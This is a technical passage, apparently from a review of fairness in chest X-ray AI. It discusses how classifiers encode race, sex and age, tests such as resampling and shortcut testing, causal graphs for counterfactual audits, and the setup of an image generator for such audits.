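These tests rule out each candidate as the whole explanation. They are weaker evidence against a combination of them, because an X-ray shows much more about a patient's build and illness than a body mass index or a yes-or-no label does. After training on MIMIC-CXR data with an equal distribution of disease, the AUC for Black patients was only 0.75, which suggests that disease plays some part. But balancing a dataset often means discarding images, so a smaller training set could also explain the drop.

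Gichoya and colleagues doubted that the networks were recognising differences in how staff take the images, because the networks worked at other hospitals and when the training images came from a single site or type of equipment. But Lotter (2024), in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, found that the settings do affect how models recognise race. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, cite Lotter's work as evidence that the view, the direction in which the beam passes through the body, is a major contributor to this effect. In a posteroanterior view the beam enters through the back, usually with the patient standing. In an anteroposterior view it enters through the front, which is common when a patient is too ill to stand. The view therefore reflects both illness and hospital routine.

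According to Lotfinia and colleagues, Lotter also reduced the underdiagnosis gap between race groups by choosing a separate decision threshold for each view. This could work if a model's scores tend to be higher for one view and that view is more common in some race groups than in others. The hospital would need to know only the view, so this avoids the main practical objections to separate thresholds for each race.

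The view does not explain every gap. Lotfinia and colleagues compared race groups within the same hospital and found significant differences in false positive rate in 114 of 117 chest X-ray models. The number fell to 102 when they also held the view fixed, and to 88 when they held age band fixed as well. Part of that fall may be due to the smaller groups, which make significance harder to reach. The comparisons also do not correct for differences in disease prevalence.

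Brightness is another possible source of information about race. In *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023) reduced each X-ray to a count of the pixels at each grey level, which discards all anatomical structure. Sutariya and Petersen report that these counts alone were enough to identify race. Grey levels depend on both the patient's body and the X-ray machine, and the result does not separate their effects.

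*RadDiff* (2026) uses a system that describes in words how two sets of X-rays differ. The study trained a network to recognise race on 15,000 X-rays, then compared the images it classified as White with those it classified as Asian, using only classifications made with more than 95 percent confidence. The descriptions concerned the circumstances of the image more than anatomy, and the paper concludes that non-biological factors largely drive race prediction. The evidence does not establish this, because the network may not use the differences the system described.

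*Lost in Translation* (2026) also casts doubt on the idea that race classifiers detect a fixed biological signal. It reports that sex and age classifiers trained on American X-rays generalised well to hospitals in other countries, but that the race classifiers' predictions differed substantially from national census figures. Some mismatch was likely anyway, because hospital patients are not a random sample of a country and racial categories differ between countries. In heart ultrasound, *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that networks predicted race much less accurately than age or sex, apparently by recognising other characteristics that differ between the groups. In chest X-rays, anatomy, illness and imaging practice probably all contribute to race predictions, but nobody has established how much each does.

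### Why encoding does not prove use

A network encodes an attribute if someone can recover it from the network's internal features, but the diagnosis may not depend on that attribute (see the first section).

Suppose a network reduces each X-ray to two features, h₁ and h₂, and the final layer computes the logit for effusion as

h₁ + h₂

Suppose also that the difference h₁ − h₂ is much higher in one race group than in the other, while the sum h₁ + h₂ has the same distribution in both. Anyone with access to the features could then recover race accurately. The diagnosis uses both features, yet it does not vary with race. Now change the final layer to

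1.2h₁ + 0.8h₂ = (h₁ + h₂) + 0.2(h₁ − h₂)

The output now shifts with race, although the features are the same. A test that measures only how well the features predict race gives the same result for both networks.

Glocker and colleagues, who illustrated the distinction with coloured shapes, applied four methods to DenseNet-121 classifiers. The classifiers were trained on CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR to predict "no finding" and pleural effusion.

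### Four methods on the same classifiers

The first method, test-set resampling, corrects for differences between the patient groups. The researchers drew images from the test set with replacement until the race groups were equal in size and similar in age and disease prevalence, then measured performance again. They had set each threshold to give a false positive rate of 20 percent over all patients. For "no finding", the false positive rate for Black patients fell from 23 to 20 percent in CheXpert and from 25 to 21 percent in MIMIC-CXR, so the mix of patients explained most of that gap. For effusion, much of the gap remained. In the resampled CheXpert data, the classifier detected 72 percent of effusions in Black patients and 78 percent in White patients.

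Resampling can match groups only on what the dataset records, so it cannot correct for smaller effusions or less accurate labels in one group. It also copies the images of the 879 Black patients in the CheXpert test set rather than adding new patients. The reported 95 percent interval for sensitivity for these patients narrowed from 68–74 percent to 71–73 percent, but copying images cannot make the estimate more precise.

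The researchers also tested each classifier on the other hospital's images. The differences in error rates stayed largely the same, which suggests that they come more from the test patients than from peculiarities of one hospital's training data. However, a bias common to both training sets would produce the same result.

The second method, transfer learning, measures whether a disease classifier encodes race. Glocker and colleagues froze a classifier, replaced its final layer and trained only the new layer to predict race. Gichoya and colleagues had used this test earlier and concluded that diagnostic models risk using race. Glocker and colleagues added comparison networks that could not have learned anything about race from X-rays.

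| Origin of the frozen CheXpert features | AUC, White | AUC, Asian | AUC, Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease classifier, all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Disease classifier, White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Network trained on everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Network with random weights | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

Features from a network never trained on X-rays predicted race as well as the disease classifier's features did. Even a network with random weights preserved some of the information about race. A high AUC on this test therefore does not show that learning to diagnose disease made the network learn race. A result near chance would be more informative, because a final layer can't use information that the features don't contain.

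For the third method, multitask learning, the researchers trained one network to predict disease, sex and race together. They reasoned that disease detection might improve if race helped with diagnosis. Detection did not improve, and on CheXpert the AUC for effusion was about 0.86 with or without the extra tasks. The joint network recognised race much better than the new layer on the frozen classifier, by about 0.17 in AUC, so the ordinary classifier had not encoded race as strongly as it could have.

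An unchanged AUC is weak evidence that a model does not use race, as Ibrahim and colleagues' sex-adjusted classifier illustrates. In the multitask experiment, the error rates did change. For effusion in Black patients in MIMIC-CXR, the joint network had a sensitivity of 74 percent and a false positive rate of 11 percent, compared with 79 and 15 percent for the ordinary classifier. Stronger encoding of race was associated with lower scores for Black patients, although random variation between training runs could also contribute.

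The fourth method is to inspect the features directly. DenseNet-121 describes each image with 1,024 features. The researchers reduced these to a few principal components, the combinations of features along which images vary most, and compared patient groups along the component that best separated disease from no disease. For the ordinary classifier, younger patients clustered near "no finding", but there was no visible pattern by race or sex. In the joint network, the first component mainly reflected sex, the second disease, and the third and fourth race, as one would expect if the network encoded race separately from disease.

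Statistical tests revealed more differences than the plots. Even on the resampled data, the ordinary classifier's output for effusion differed significantly between Black patients and each of the other two groups. Glocker and colleagues concluded that there was no strong evidence that the classifier used race, but they could not rule out a weaker dependence. A difference in outputs might come from reliance on race or from real differences in the patients' disease.

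The same team later inspected the foundation model from the previous section, which had larger gaps than an ordinary DenseNet. According to Physician's Weekly, 10 of 12 comparisons between sexes and race groups showed significant differences in the model's features, compared with four for the DenseNet. RSNA's *AI Chest X-ray Model Analysis Reveals Race and Sex Bias* (2023) reports that the differences between men and women and between Asian and Black patients were in features related to disease detection. This is stronger evidence that the model may use sex or race than a successful prediction of race, because the diagnosis comes from those features.

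Lotfinia and colleagues' 2026 experiments weaken the case that the main body of the network causes the gaps between race groups. They trained 22 networks on chest X-rays using different objectives, some on race-balanced data and some on reports without demographic terms, and also included a network with random weights. In every network, race groups within a hospital differed significantly in false positive rate but not in AUC. But random features also carry information about race, and the final layer that the researchers fitted to them could have used it. Changing how the rest of the network is trained therefore does not rule out that the final layer relies on race.

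### Shortcut testing

If a classifier uses age as a shortcut, making it encode age more or less strongly should change how unequally it performs for patients of different ages. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, 2023) tests for this. It defines a shortcut as an effect of the attribute that makes performance less equal without considerably improving it. This definition allows a classifier to make legitimate use of attributes such as age, which can be a guide to disease.

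They began with an effusion classifier for the NIH images and added a second output that predicts age from the same features. During training, the error in predicting age also adjusts the shared features. Multiplying that adjustment by a positive number makes the network encode age more strongly, while a negative number reverses the adjustment, making age harder to predict from the features. They trained 125 networks, using 25 multipliers with five random starts each.

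To measure how strongly each network encoded age, the researchers froze its features and trained a new layer to predict age from them. A network trained only to predict age had an average error of 6.4 years, while guessing the mean age for everybody gave an average error of 13.6 years. The ordinary effusion classifier's features gave an error of 11.9 years, so it encoded age weakly.

They measured inequality by fitting two logistic curves that relate age to the chance of a positive output, one for patients with an effusion and one for patients without. If b₁ and b₀ are the slopes per year of age, then

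separation = (|b₁| + |b₀|)/2

A separation of zero means that neither error rate rises or falls steadily with age. A slope of 0.02 multiplies the odds of a positive output by e^(0.02 × 10), or about 1.22, for every ten years. Finally, Brown and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between age-prediction error and separation across the networks. They take a negative correlation as the sign of a shortcut, because it means that networks with less information about age treat ages more equally.

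The researchers repeated the test after removing training images to widen or narrow the age gap between patients with and without effusion. They also tried the test on a skin disease model.

| Training data | Mean age difference | Rank correlation | p value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion, original | 3.1 years | −0.22 | 0.016 |
| Effusion, difference enlarged | 11.2 years | −0.67 | below 0.001 |
| Effusion, ages balanced | about 0 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
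| Acne | 18.6 years | −0.18 | 0.07 |

The test detected the age shortcut that the researchers had deliberately strengthened and found no shortcut after they balanced the ages in the training data. The experiment also confirms that how well a network encodes age is a poor measure of how much it uses age. Among networks whose features predicted age to within 8.5 to 9.5 years, average separation was 0.0016 with balanced training data and 0.0384 with the enlarged age difference. The researchers calculated that performance changed by 1.6 percent per decade of age with the balanced data and by 47 percent with the enlarged difference.

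For race, they tested classifiers for an enlarged heart on CheXpert images of Black and White patients. Networks that encoded race more strongly had larger gaps in error rates (correlation 0.47). Some networks had smaller gaps than the original without a lower AUC. These results are more direct evidence of a racial shortcut than any of the four methods gave, though they concern a different finding.

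Brown and colleagues present acne as a case where performance is unequal but shortcut learning is probably not the cause. The acne result is better read as inconclusive, because its correlation is close to the one for effusion in the original data and only one of the two is significant at the 5 percent level.

Shortcut testing examines a training procedure by retraining the network many times, so a hospital can't use it to audit a finished product it has bought. Brown and colleagues add that the test doesn't measure how strong a shortcut is, and that it can mislead if the multipliers don't vary the encoding widely or if some groups are small. It can also miss reliance that happens to narrow a gap.

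### Removing the encoding, then changing hospital

For *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR, covering four labels, four attributes (age, race, sex, and sex combined with race) and six training methods. Networks that encoded an attribute more strongly tended to have larger gaps in error rates between groups. The correlation was 0.82 for "no finding" and age, 0.71 for effusion and race, and 0.59 for pneumothorax and sex. Because the networks also differed in other training settings, these correlations do not prove that encoding caused the gaps.

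Some of the training methods were designed to remove this dependence. One trains a second network to predict the patient's group from the classifier's features, while the classifier learns features that prevent it from doing so. Another focuses training on the group with the worst results. Within MIMIC-CXR, both could close the gap with little loss of AUC. For "no finding", however, fairer networks had larger differences in calibration between groups, which is the conflict described in the previous section.

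The researchers then tested the networks on five other collections. Networks with a high AUC in MIMIC-CXR generally had a high AUC elsewhere, but those with small gaps in MIMIC-CXR were less consistent. The correlation between the gap in MIMIC-CXR and the gap elsewhere was 0.98 for effusion and age. It was −0.50 for pneumothorax and the combination of sex and race, so networks with smaller gaps in MIMIC-CXR tended to have larger gaps elsewhere. Of the 16 combinations of label and attribute, five had negative correlations and three had positive correlations below 0.5.

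In one example, a "no finding" network trained on CheXpert had almost no sex gap on CheXpert images. On MIMIC-CXR images, it wrongly classified ill women as healthy about 3 percentage points more often than ill men. The move to a new hospital had raised the error rate by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men.

A developer usually has to choose a network before seeing the new hospital's data. Yang and colleagues compared several ways of choosing, across 42 combinations of outside dataset, label and attribute. Picking the network that encoded the attribute least led to smaller gaps at the new hospital, on average, than picking the one with the smallest gap in MIMIC-CXR. The training method that hides the group from a second network also did best on average. The reported p value for the first comparison is about 10⁻⁹³, far smaller than 42 cases could produce, so the calculation probably treated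 repeated resamples as separate evidence. Only one of the outside datasets, CheXpert, has the records needed to test race.

Newer work gives mixed support to the idea that models that encode age, sex or race less strongly perform more fairly on other datasets. Sutariya and Petersen either cropped each image to a box around the lungs or blacked out everything outside the lungs, then trained disease classifiers on MIMIC-CXR and tested them on CheXpert.

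| Tested on CheXpert | AUC for race | AUC for disease | Race gap in disease AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 0.623 | 0.742 | 0.078 |
| Cropped to the lungs | 0.593 | 0.738 | 0.068 |
| Everything outside the lungs blacked out | 0.566 | 0.696 | 0.079 |

Blacking out the surroundings removed the most information about race, but it did not narrow the gap and made diagnosis worse. Cropping narrowed the gap slightly, though the paper gives no margin of error. On MIMIC-CXR itself, neither method changed the encoding of race much. Randomly altering the training images may be a simpler remedy. Wang, Kuo and colleagues (2024) report in *Drop the shortcuts* that these alterations improve fairness and make race harder to detect.

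*ShortKit-ML*, a framework that combines several tests for shortcuts, also cites evidence that traces of bias can persist in a network's features after developers have tried to remove them. Large foundation models add to the difficulty. Yang and colleagues found in 2025 that one such model, CheXzero, encodes substantial demographic information, significantly more than radiologists can infer from the images.

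### What tests on real images leave uncontrolled

None of these tests keeps the patient the same and changes only the attribute. Resampling can match a 60-year-old Black man with an effusion to a 60-year-old White man with an effusion, but the two may differ in the amount of fluid, the heart and the X-ray view. Transfer learning and feature inspection describe averages over many such patients. Multitask learning and shortcut testing keep the patients the same but change the network. If its output changes, the cause may be the loss of information about race or of something else that the training removed with it.

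In *Visualizing chest X-ray dataset biases using GANs*, Liang, Ni and Balakrishnan (2023) trained an image generator on 164,548 frontal X-rays from CheXpert. The generator represents each image as a list of numbers. The researchers found the direction in the space of these lists that best separates two race groups, and moved individual images along it. Moving images between White and Black changed the shape of the shoulder bones and the right lung, and made the lungs more opaque. Moving them between Asian and White changed the shape of the whole chest and enlarged it. Such widespread changes fit the earlier finding that covering any one part of the image hardly affects race recognition.

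But that direction captures every average difference between the groups in CheXpert, not only race. In the CheXpert sample used by Glocker and colleagues, Black patients are on average five to eight years younger than the other groups, and 33 percent of their images show an effusion, compared with 41 percent for White patients. Moving an image from White towards Black may therefore also make the patient look younger and reduce the visible fluid. If a classifier then no longer detected an effusion, an auditor could not tell whether the change in race, age or fluid was responsible.

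## Drawing the causal graph and stating its assumptions

Liang and colleagues' method could not separate a change of race from changes in age or disease. A causal graph shows which characteristics should change together and which should stay the same. It has one node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, and no path along the arrows returns to its starting point. The auditor draws the graph from medical knowledge. Data can contradict parts of it but cannot prove it right.

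### The graph for MIMIC-CXR

For MIMIC-CXR, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues drew a graph with five variables: age, sex, race, pleural effusion and the image. One arrow runs from age to effusion. Four more run to the image, from age, sex, race and effusion. As equations, the graph is

age := u₁,  sex := u₂,  race := u₃

effusion := f(age, u₄)

image := g(age, sex, race, effusion, u₅)

where the five noise terms are independent of one another. Xia et al., in *Mitigating attribute amplification in counterfactual image generation*, use the same graph.

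Each arrow is a claim about what an intervention would do. The arrow from age to effusion means that making a population older would change how common effusions are. This arrow stands for a longer chain, since older people more often have heart failure and cancer, which cause fluid to collect. The arrow from age to the image covers everything else that ageing changes on an X-ray, such as the bones and the aorta. The arrow from sex to the image covers breast tissue and chest size, and the one from effusion to the image covers the fluid and whatever usually comes with it.

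The arrow from race to the image is the hardest to justify. The image features that networks use to predict race may come partly from illness or imaging practice, and some researchers doubt that race can be a cause.

Leaving out an arrow is also an assumption, and a stronger one than including it, because it rules out a direct effect. The graph has no arrow from sex or race to effusion, so among patients of the same age, effusion should be equally common in both sexes and in every race group. It also has no arrows among age, sex and race, so the three should be unrelated in the data.

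The MIMIC-CXR data contradict some of this. In the sample that Glocker and colleagues used, sex and race are related, since women make up a larger share of Black patients' scans than of White patients'. Effusion labels are also less common on Black patients' images (16 percent, against 27 percent for White patients). Age probably explains only a small part of that 11-point difference, because the Black patients are at most five years younger on average. As a rough guide to the effect of age, *To do(x) or not to do(x)* (Ibrahim, Evans and Kamnitsas, 2026) reports that CheXpert patients with an effusion are 63.1 years old on average and those without one 58.7. Given the spread of ages in CheXpert, this means prevalence rises by about a third of a percentage point per year of age, so five years would account for about 2 of the 11 points. Age could explain the whole difference only if its effect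 in MIMIC-CXR were more than six times as strong.

The difference means that at least one of the graph's assumptions is wrong for these data. It does not prove that race causes effusion, because an unmeasured common cause, the way patients enter the dataset, or errors in the labels could also produce it.

A missing arrow between two patient characteristics matters when the auditor wants a change in one to carry over to the other, as when a patient grows older and may develop an effusion. It makes no difference when the auditor changes only race and holds age, sex and effusion at their recorded values. The image equation takes all four as inputs, so the generator can learn the effect of each from patients who share the other three, even if the four are related.

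### Hospital, insurance, scanner and body size

Variables left out of the graph become part of the noise. This is harmless if they are unrelated to age, sex, race and effusion. Otherwise, the consequences depend on whether they are effects or causes of those four variables.

Body size is partly an effect of sex. If the graph omits it, its effect becomes part of the arrow from sex to the image, so changing a patient's sex from male to female also makes the body smaller, which is arguably what the auditor wants. But obesity also contributes to heart disease, and thereby to effusion, and it makes the image hazier. Body size is therefore also a common cause of effusion and the image, and if the graph omits it, the generator may learn to make the body larger whenever it adds fluid.

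Adding body size to the graph would help only where hospitals recorded it. *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* reports that body mass index is available for 70.4 percent of MIMIC-CXR patients, who have more images on average than the rest. An audit limited to those patients would describe a more heavily imaged group than the full dataset.

Insurance may affect an X-ray indirectly, by changing how long people wait before they come to hospital. If patients on Medicaid arrive later, with more fluid around the lungs, and are more often Black, then Black patients' effusions will be larger on average. Because the graph records only whether an effusion is present, not its size, the generator would treat the extra fluid as an effect of race and add some whenever it changed a patient from White to Black. A classifier that responds only to fluid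 would change its output, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that it relies on race.

The scanner can mislead in the same way if different groups of patients pass through wards with different equipment. Hospital is constant within each of the three large collections, but it becomes a powerful common cause when researchers pool them. Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, give the make-up of three collections, one of them from Brazil:

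| | CheXpert | NIH | BRAX (Brazil) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean age | 60.4 | 46.9 | 45.7 |
| Images with effusion | 43.8% | 11.9% | 5.4% |
| Frontal images with the beam entering from the front | 84.6% | 40.0% | 30.3% |

A generator trained on all three without a variable for hospital could learn to give patients with an effusion the look of Stanford's X-rays.

### Variants with lung size and view position

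Other researchers have moved some of these variables out of the noise and into the graph. Ibrahim, Evans and Kamnitsas added lung size for CheXpert. In their graph, age and effusion both affect lung size, because lungs lose volume with age and fluid compresses them. Xing and colleagues added the view for the NIH images. They reason that patients with a larger effusion are less mobile, so staff more often X-ray them lying down, with the beam entering from the front.

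| | Arrows among the patient variables | Direct causes of the image |
|---|---|---|
| De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues | age → effusion | age, sex, race, effusion |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | age → effusion; age → lung size; effusion → lung size | age, sex, effusion, lung size |
| Xing and colleagues | age → effusion → view | age, sex, effusion, view |

Adding a variable to the graph lets the auditor control it. In the graph for MIMIC-CXR, adding an effusion also adds whatever usually accompanies it, including smaller lungs and a bedside view. With lung size in the graph, the auditor can add fluid and either keep the lungs at their original size or let them shrink. Adding a variable can also introduce new mistakes. Ibrahim and colleagues draw no arrow from sex to lung size, although men's lungs are larger on average. If their generator changes a patient's sex from male to female, the lungs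 stay the same size, so the audit could miss a classifier that uses lung size as a sign of sex.

An audit can also either hold the view fixed or let it change with effusion according to the graph. Xing and colleagues set effusion to a new value in 1,500 images, and when they let the view follow, it changed in 307 of them. According to a separate classifier, effusion changed as intended in 82.7 percent of those 307 cases, whether or not the view changed too. Letting the view change made the images less realistic and harder to change back. It also makes an audit harder to interpret, because a change in the audited classifier's output could then be a response to the effusion or to the view.

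Xing and colleagues specified these arrows by hand rather than deriving them from the data. In their graph, age affects the view only through effusion, but frail old patients may need an X-ray in bed for many other reasons. The graph also omits race, which is not recorded for the NIH images.

### What the data must satisfy

Even if the arrows are correct, the causal graph is of little use unless the data meet the conditions a generator needs to learn the relationships in the graph. Four of these conditions matter most for chest X-rays.

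The first assumption is that no unmeasured variable is a common cause of two variables in the graph. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that this may be too restrictive in practice, and that conclusions depend strictly on the assumed model being correct. Xing and colleagues point out that the assumption cannot be tested from images and labels alone, but they did test one consequence of it, that the noise inferred from an image should contain no information about the patient's attributes. In one version of their generator, a linear model could still use the noise to predict the view with an AUC of 0.97, sex with 0.76 and effusion with 0.57. So when this generator changes the sex in a man's X-ray, the noise it carries over still contains information about the original sex. This could be due to an unmeasured common cause or an imperfect generator.

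A second condition concerns how patients enter the dataset. MIMIC-CXR includes only patients who needed an X-ray at one Boston hospital, so they are not a random sample. *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* describes them as skewed towards emergency and intensive care, with 60.5 percent of frontal images taken on portable equipment. This kind of selection can make two variables related in the dataset even if they are unrelated in the population.

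Suppose two hypothetical groups, A and B, each have 1,000 people, 100 of whom have an effusion. Everyone with an effusion gets an X-ray. Among the 900 people in each group without an effusion, 30 percent get an X-ray in group A and 60 percent in group B, perhaps because more people in group B use the emergency department for minor complaints.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| X-rayed, with effusion | 100 | 100 |
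| X-rayed, without effusion | 270 | 540 |
| Share of X-rayed patients with effusion | 27% | 16% |

These are the shares for White and Black patients in MIMIC-CXR. The example shows that selection could have produced the real difference without any arrow from race to effusion, but it doesn't show that this happened.

Researchers also select patients. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues kept only patients with an effusion or no finding, so their generator never learned what an effusion looks like alongside pneumonia. *AI alignment in medical imaging*, another audit with counterfactual images, uses only patients recorded as Asian, Black or White to balance the groups and stabilise training, so its results don't cover anyone else.

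The labels also have to be correct. The graph shows effusion causing the image, but the recorded label is an effect of the image, because a program extracts it from a radiologist's report on the X-ray. The label matches the patient's actual condition only as far as the radiologist and the program were right. If radiologists miss small effusions more often in women, some women labelled healthy will have fluid on their X-rays, and the generator will learn to include a little fluid in its images of healthy women.

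Discarding doubtful labels reduces such errors but again selects which patients stay in the data. *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* used only definite positive and negative labels, which left between 12,448 and 81,015 of 230,697 images, depending on the finding. Xing and colleagues found so many errors in BRAX's labels for tubes and other devices that they dropped every image on which their own device classifier was less than 85 percent confident. This removed about a quarter of the frontal images, presumably including those where a device was hard to see.

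The demographic labels have problems too. *(Predictable) performance bias in unsupervised anomaly detection* notes that the datasets record gender, whereas an X-ray shows anatomy. The two coincide for most patients. A patient's recorded race can also change from one hospital stay to the next.

Finally, the data must include enough patients with every combination of attributes that the auditor wants to generate. CheXpert has about 191,000 frontal images, but only about 5 percent of its patients are Black, and a third of Black patients' images show an effusion. If ages follow a bell curve with CheXpert's mean and spread, about 2 percent of images are of patients under 25. That leaves about 70 images of young Black patients with an effusion, perhaps half of them women. For such a patient, the generator has to extrapolate from people who differ in age, race or sex.

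Ibrahim and colleagues trained an effusion classifier on data in which every man was healthy and every woman had an effusion. On ordinary test images its AUC was 0.503, no better than chance. They then trained a generator on the same data and used it to produce the missing images of healthy women and ill men. Adding these images raised the classifier's AUC only to 0.527, because the generator could not separate the signs of effusion from those of sex. When 5 percent of each sex were exceptions to the pattern, the classifier's AUC was 0.818 without generated images and 0.843 with them.

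### Making a 40-year-old patient 80

Suppose 10 percent of 40-year-olds and 30 percent of 80-year-olds in a dataset have an effusion. An auditor takes the X-ray of a 40-year-old without an effusion and sets the patient's age to 80. Should the new image show an effusion?

If the change follows the arrow from age to effusion, the answer depends on the patient's noise term. Xing and colleagues use a simple rule. Each patient has a number u, drawn evenly between 0 and 1, and has an effusion if u is below the prevalence at the patient's age. This patient has no effusion at 40, so u must be at least 0.1. At 80, the patient has an effusion if u is below 0.3. The probability is therefore

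(0.3 − 0.1)/(1 − 0.1) = 0.2/0.9 ≈ 22%

The probability is lower than the 30 percent prevalence because the healthy X-ray at 40 is evidence that the patient is less prone to effusion than average. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues draw the noise with the Gumbel-max method instead, which gives the same probability for a disease that is either present or absent.

The rule is monotone, meaning that if prevalence rises with age, ageing can give a patient an effusion but never remove one. Of 1,000 such 40-year-olds, the 100 who have an effusion keep it, and 200 of the other 900 (22 percent) acquire one. The same prevalences also allow the opposite extreme, in which all 100 lose their effusion and 300 of the other 900 (33 percent) acquire one. Any probability of acquiring an effusion between 22 and 33 percent fits the same data and the same graph.

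Alternatively, the auditor can hold disease fixed. The patient then looks 80 but has no effusion, and the probability of acquiring one is zero.

The choice between these determines what the audit measures. If disease changes with age, the audit measures how the diagnosis would change had the patient been 80, including any change in health. A perfect classifier would change its output for 22 percent of these patients because they would now have an effusion, so this result is not evidence of bias. If disease is fixed, a perfect classifier would never change its output, so any change is a response to other signs of age or to an error in the generated image. An auditor looking for improper dependence on age should therefore hold disease fixed or compare each new output with the patient's new disease status.

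Letting disease depend on age can also be impractical. Xing and colleagues' graph allows it, but changing age in their fitted model changed effusion so rarely that they could not evaluate the images reliably.

### When the data and the graph allow two answers

The age example gives only a range of probabilities for a yes-or-no disease. For a continuous image feature, two models can fit the data equally well and still disagree completely about a patient, as with the lung heights in the first section.

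Let s be 0 or 1 for the two sexes, let u be standard normal noise (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), and let x be some measurement on the X-ray. Consider two possible equations:

x = s + u

x = s + (1 − 2s)u

Both models have the same graph and, because the bell curve is symmetric, produce identical data. But for a patient with s = 0 and x = 1, setting s to 1 gives x = 2 under x = s + u and x = 0 under the alternative.

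The disagreement can change the result of an audit. Suppose a classifier reports disease whenever x is above 0.5. Under both equations, it reports disease for 31 percent of patients with s = 0, and for 69 percent of those same patients after s is changed to 1. The average effect of changing s is therefore 38 percentage points in both models. But the flip rate, the share of patients whose diagnosis changes, is 38 percent under x = s + u and 100 percent under the alternative.

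*Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* calls a counterfactual identifiable if all models that fit the observed data give the same answer, and notes that having noise independent of the parents does not guarantee this. For a single measurement, requiring x to increase with u would exclude the second equation. Whole images need further conditions, which depend on how the generator works.

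### Three ways to change an attribute

Drawing a causal graph takes effort and may introduce errors. Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether it is worthwhile by comparing three versions of one generator. When the user changes a variable, the first version holds all other variables fixed. The second also changes the variables associated with it in the data, regardless of which is the cause, so adding an effusion also makes the patient older. The third uses the causal graph and changes only the variables downstream of the one the user changed.

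The researchers began with images of coloured handwritten digits. They had written the causal rules for these images, so they could check the answers. Across four different graphs, the causal version was always the best or not significantly worse than the best. The version that held everything else fixed failed when the user changed a cause, because the effects should have changed too. The version that followed associations failed when the user changed an effect, because it wrongly changed the cause as well. When the researchers reversed the arrows in the causal version's graph, it did only as well as the worse of the other two in each test.

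On CheXpert, they used the graph with lung size and evaluated the images with separately trained predictors. They also tested whether generated images could improve an effusion classifier. They sampled training data in which effusion was unusually common in women and rare in men, then added one generated image per real image to restore the balance. They varied the strength of the imbalance and the share of patients with labels, which gave 21 settings. The table shows their results for counterfactual images.

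| | No generated images | Others held fixed | Associations followed | Causal graph followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in age after effusion changed (years) | – | 3.5 | 9.7 | 3.8 |
| Error in age after lung size changed (years) | – | 3.7 | 10.6 | 3.8 |
| Effusion wrongly changed with lung size | – | 32% | 56% | 31% |
| Mismatch between new age and effusion (years) | – | 23.7 | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| AUC for effusion, average of 21 settings | 0.789 | 0.798 | 0.815 | 0.817 |
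| Sex gap on MIMIC-CXR | 0.021 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.019 |
| AUC gap between age groups on MIMIC-CXR | 0.087 | 0.062 | 0.077 | 0.067 |

The first three rows are the most relevant to an audit. The version that followed associations changed patients' apparent age by about ten years when it should have changed only the fluid or the lungs. The other versions kept apparent age within four years, close to the error of about three years when the researchers set age itself. Even with the causal graph, changing lung size wrongly added or removed an effusion in 31 percent of cases, so a correct graph does not guarantee that the generator can separate two features that overlap in the image.

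The fourth row needs more caution. With no true counterfactuals to compare against, the researchers changed a patient's age, measured effusion in the new image and tried to recover the new age from that measurement. An error of 8.3 years is surprisingly small given how weakly effusion is linked to age, so the effusion measurement may have picked up other signs of age. In this row, it also counts as a fault that effusion did not change with age, although an auditor who holds disease fixed would want that.

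Knowing which variables are related improved the classifier's accuracy, but the direction of the arrows hardly mattered. Following associations and following the causal graph gave almost the same average AUC, about 0.02 higher than holding the other variables fixed. This advantage appeared mostly when few patients had labels, and the three versions performed similarly when all labels were available. Generating entirely new patients instead of altering real ones gave a slightly higher average AUC, up to 0.823 with the causal graph.

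Direction mattered more for fairness. To measure the gaps, the researchers trained the classifiers on CheXpert with 10 percent of the labels and tested them on MIMIC-CXR. All three versions reduced the gap between age groups, but the version that followed associations reduced it least. It tended to make healthy patients young and patients with an effusion old, which strengthened the link between age and disease already in the data. For altered images, the causal version did no better than the version that held everything fixed (0.067 against 0.062). It did slightly better for entirely new images (0.052 against 0.055), but differences this small may be due to chance.

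Ibrahim and colleagues used the images to train classifiers and left testing finished classifiers to future work, but their comparison is relevant to setting up an audit. Following associations is unsuitable because changing a White patient in MIMIC-CXR to Black would also make an effusion less likely. In De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues' graph, race and sex affect only the image, so the other two approaches give the same result for those two attributes and differ only when the auditor changes age.

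## Building the image generator

In the graph that De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues drew for MIMIC-CXR, sex and race affect only the image. An audit of either attribute therefore depends on the graph's equation for the image, g(age, sex, race, effusion, u). The image generator is a neural network that takes the place of g. It must turn attributes and noise into an X-ray, and also recover the noise u from a patient's X-ray and true attributes. For lung height, recovering the noise took one subtraction. It is harder for an X-ray of 192 by 192 pixels, which has 36,864 brightness values, and many networks that generate convincing images offer no exact way to recover the noise from the image.

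### One X-ray through abduction, action and prediction

A generator of the kind that De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues built consists of two networks, an encoder and a decoder. For the man from the first section, whose X-ray scored 0.62 for effusion, the encoder takes the X-ray and his true attributes and returns a list of numbers, z, that summarises his individual appearance, such as his build and posture. The decoder takes z and the attributes and returns two numbers for each pixel: a mean μ, which is the predicted brightness, and a spread σ, which is the typical distance of real pixels from that mean.

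In abduction, the encoder computes z and the decoder computes μ and σ at the true attributes. If x is the actual brightness of a pixel, its remaining noise is

ε = (x − μ)/σ

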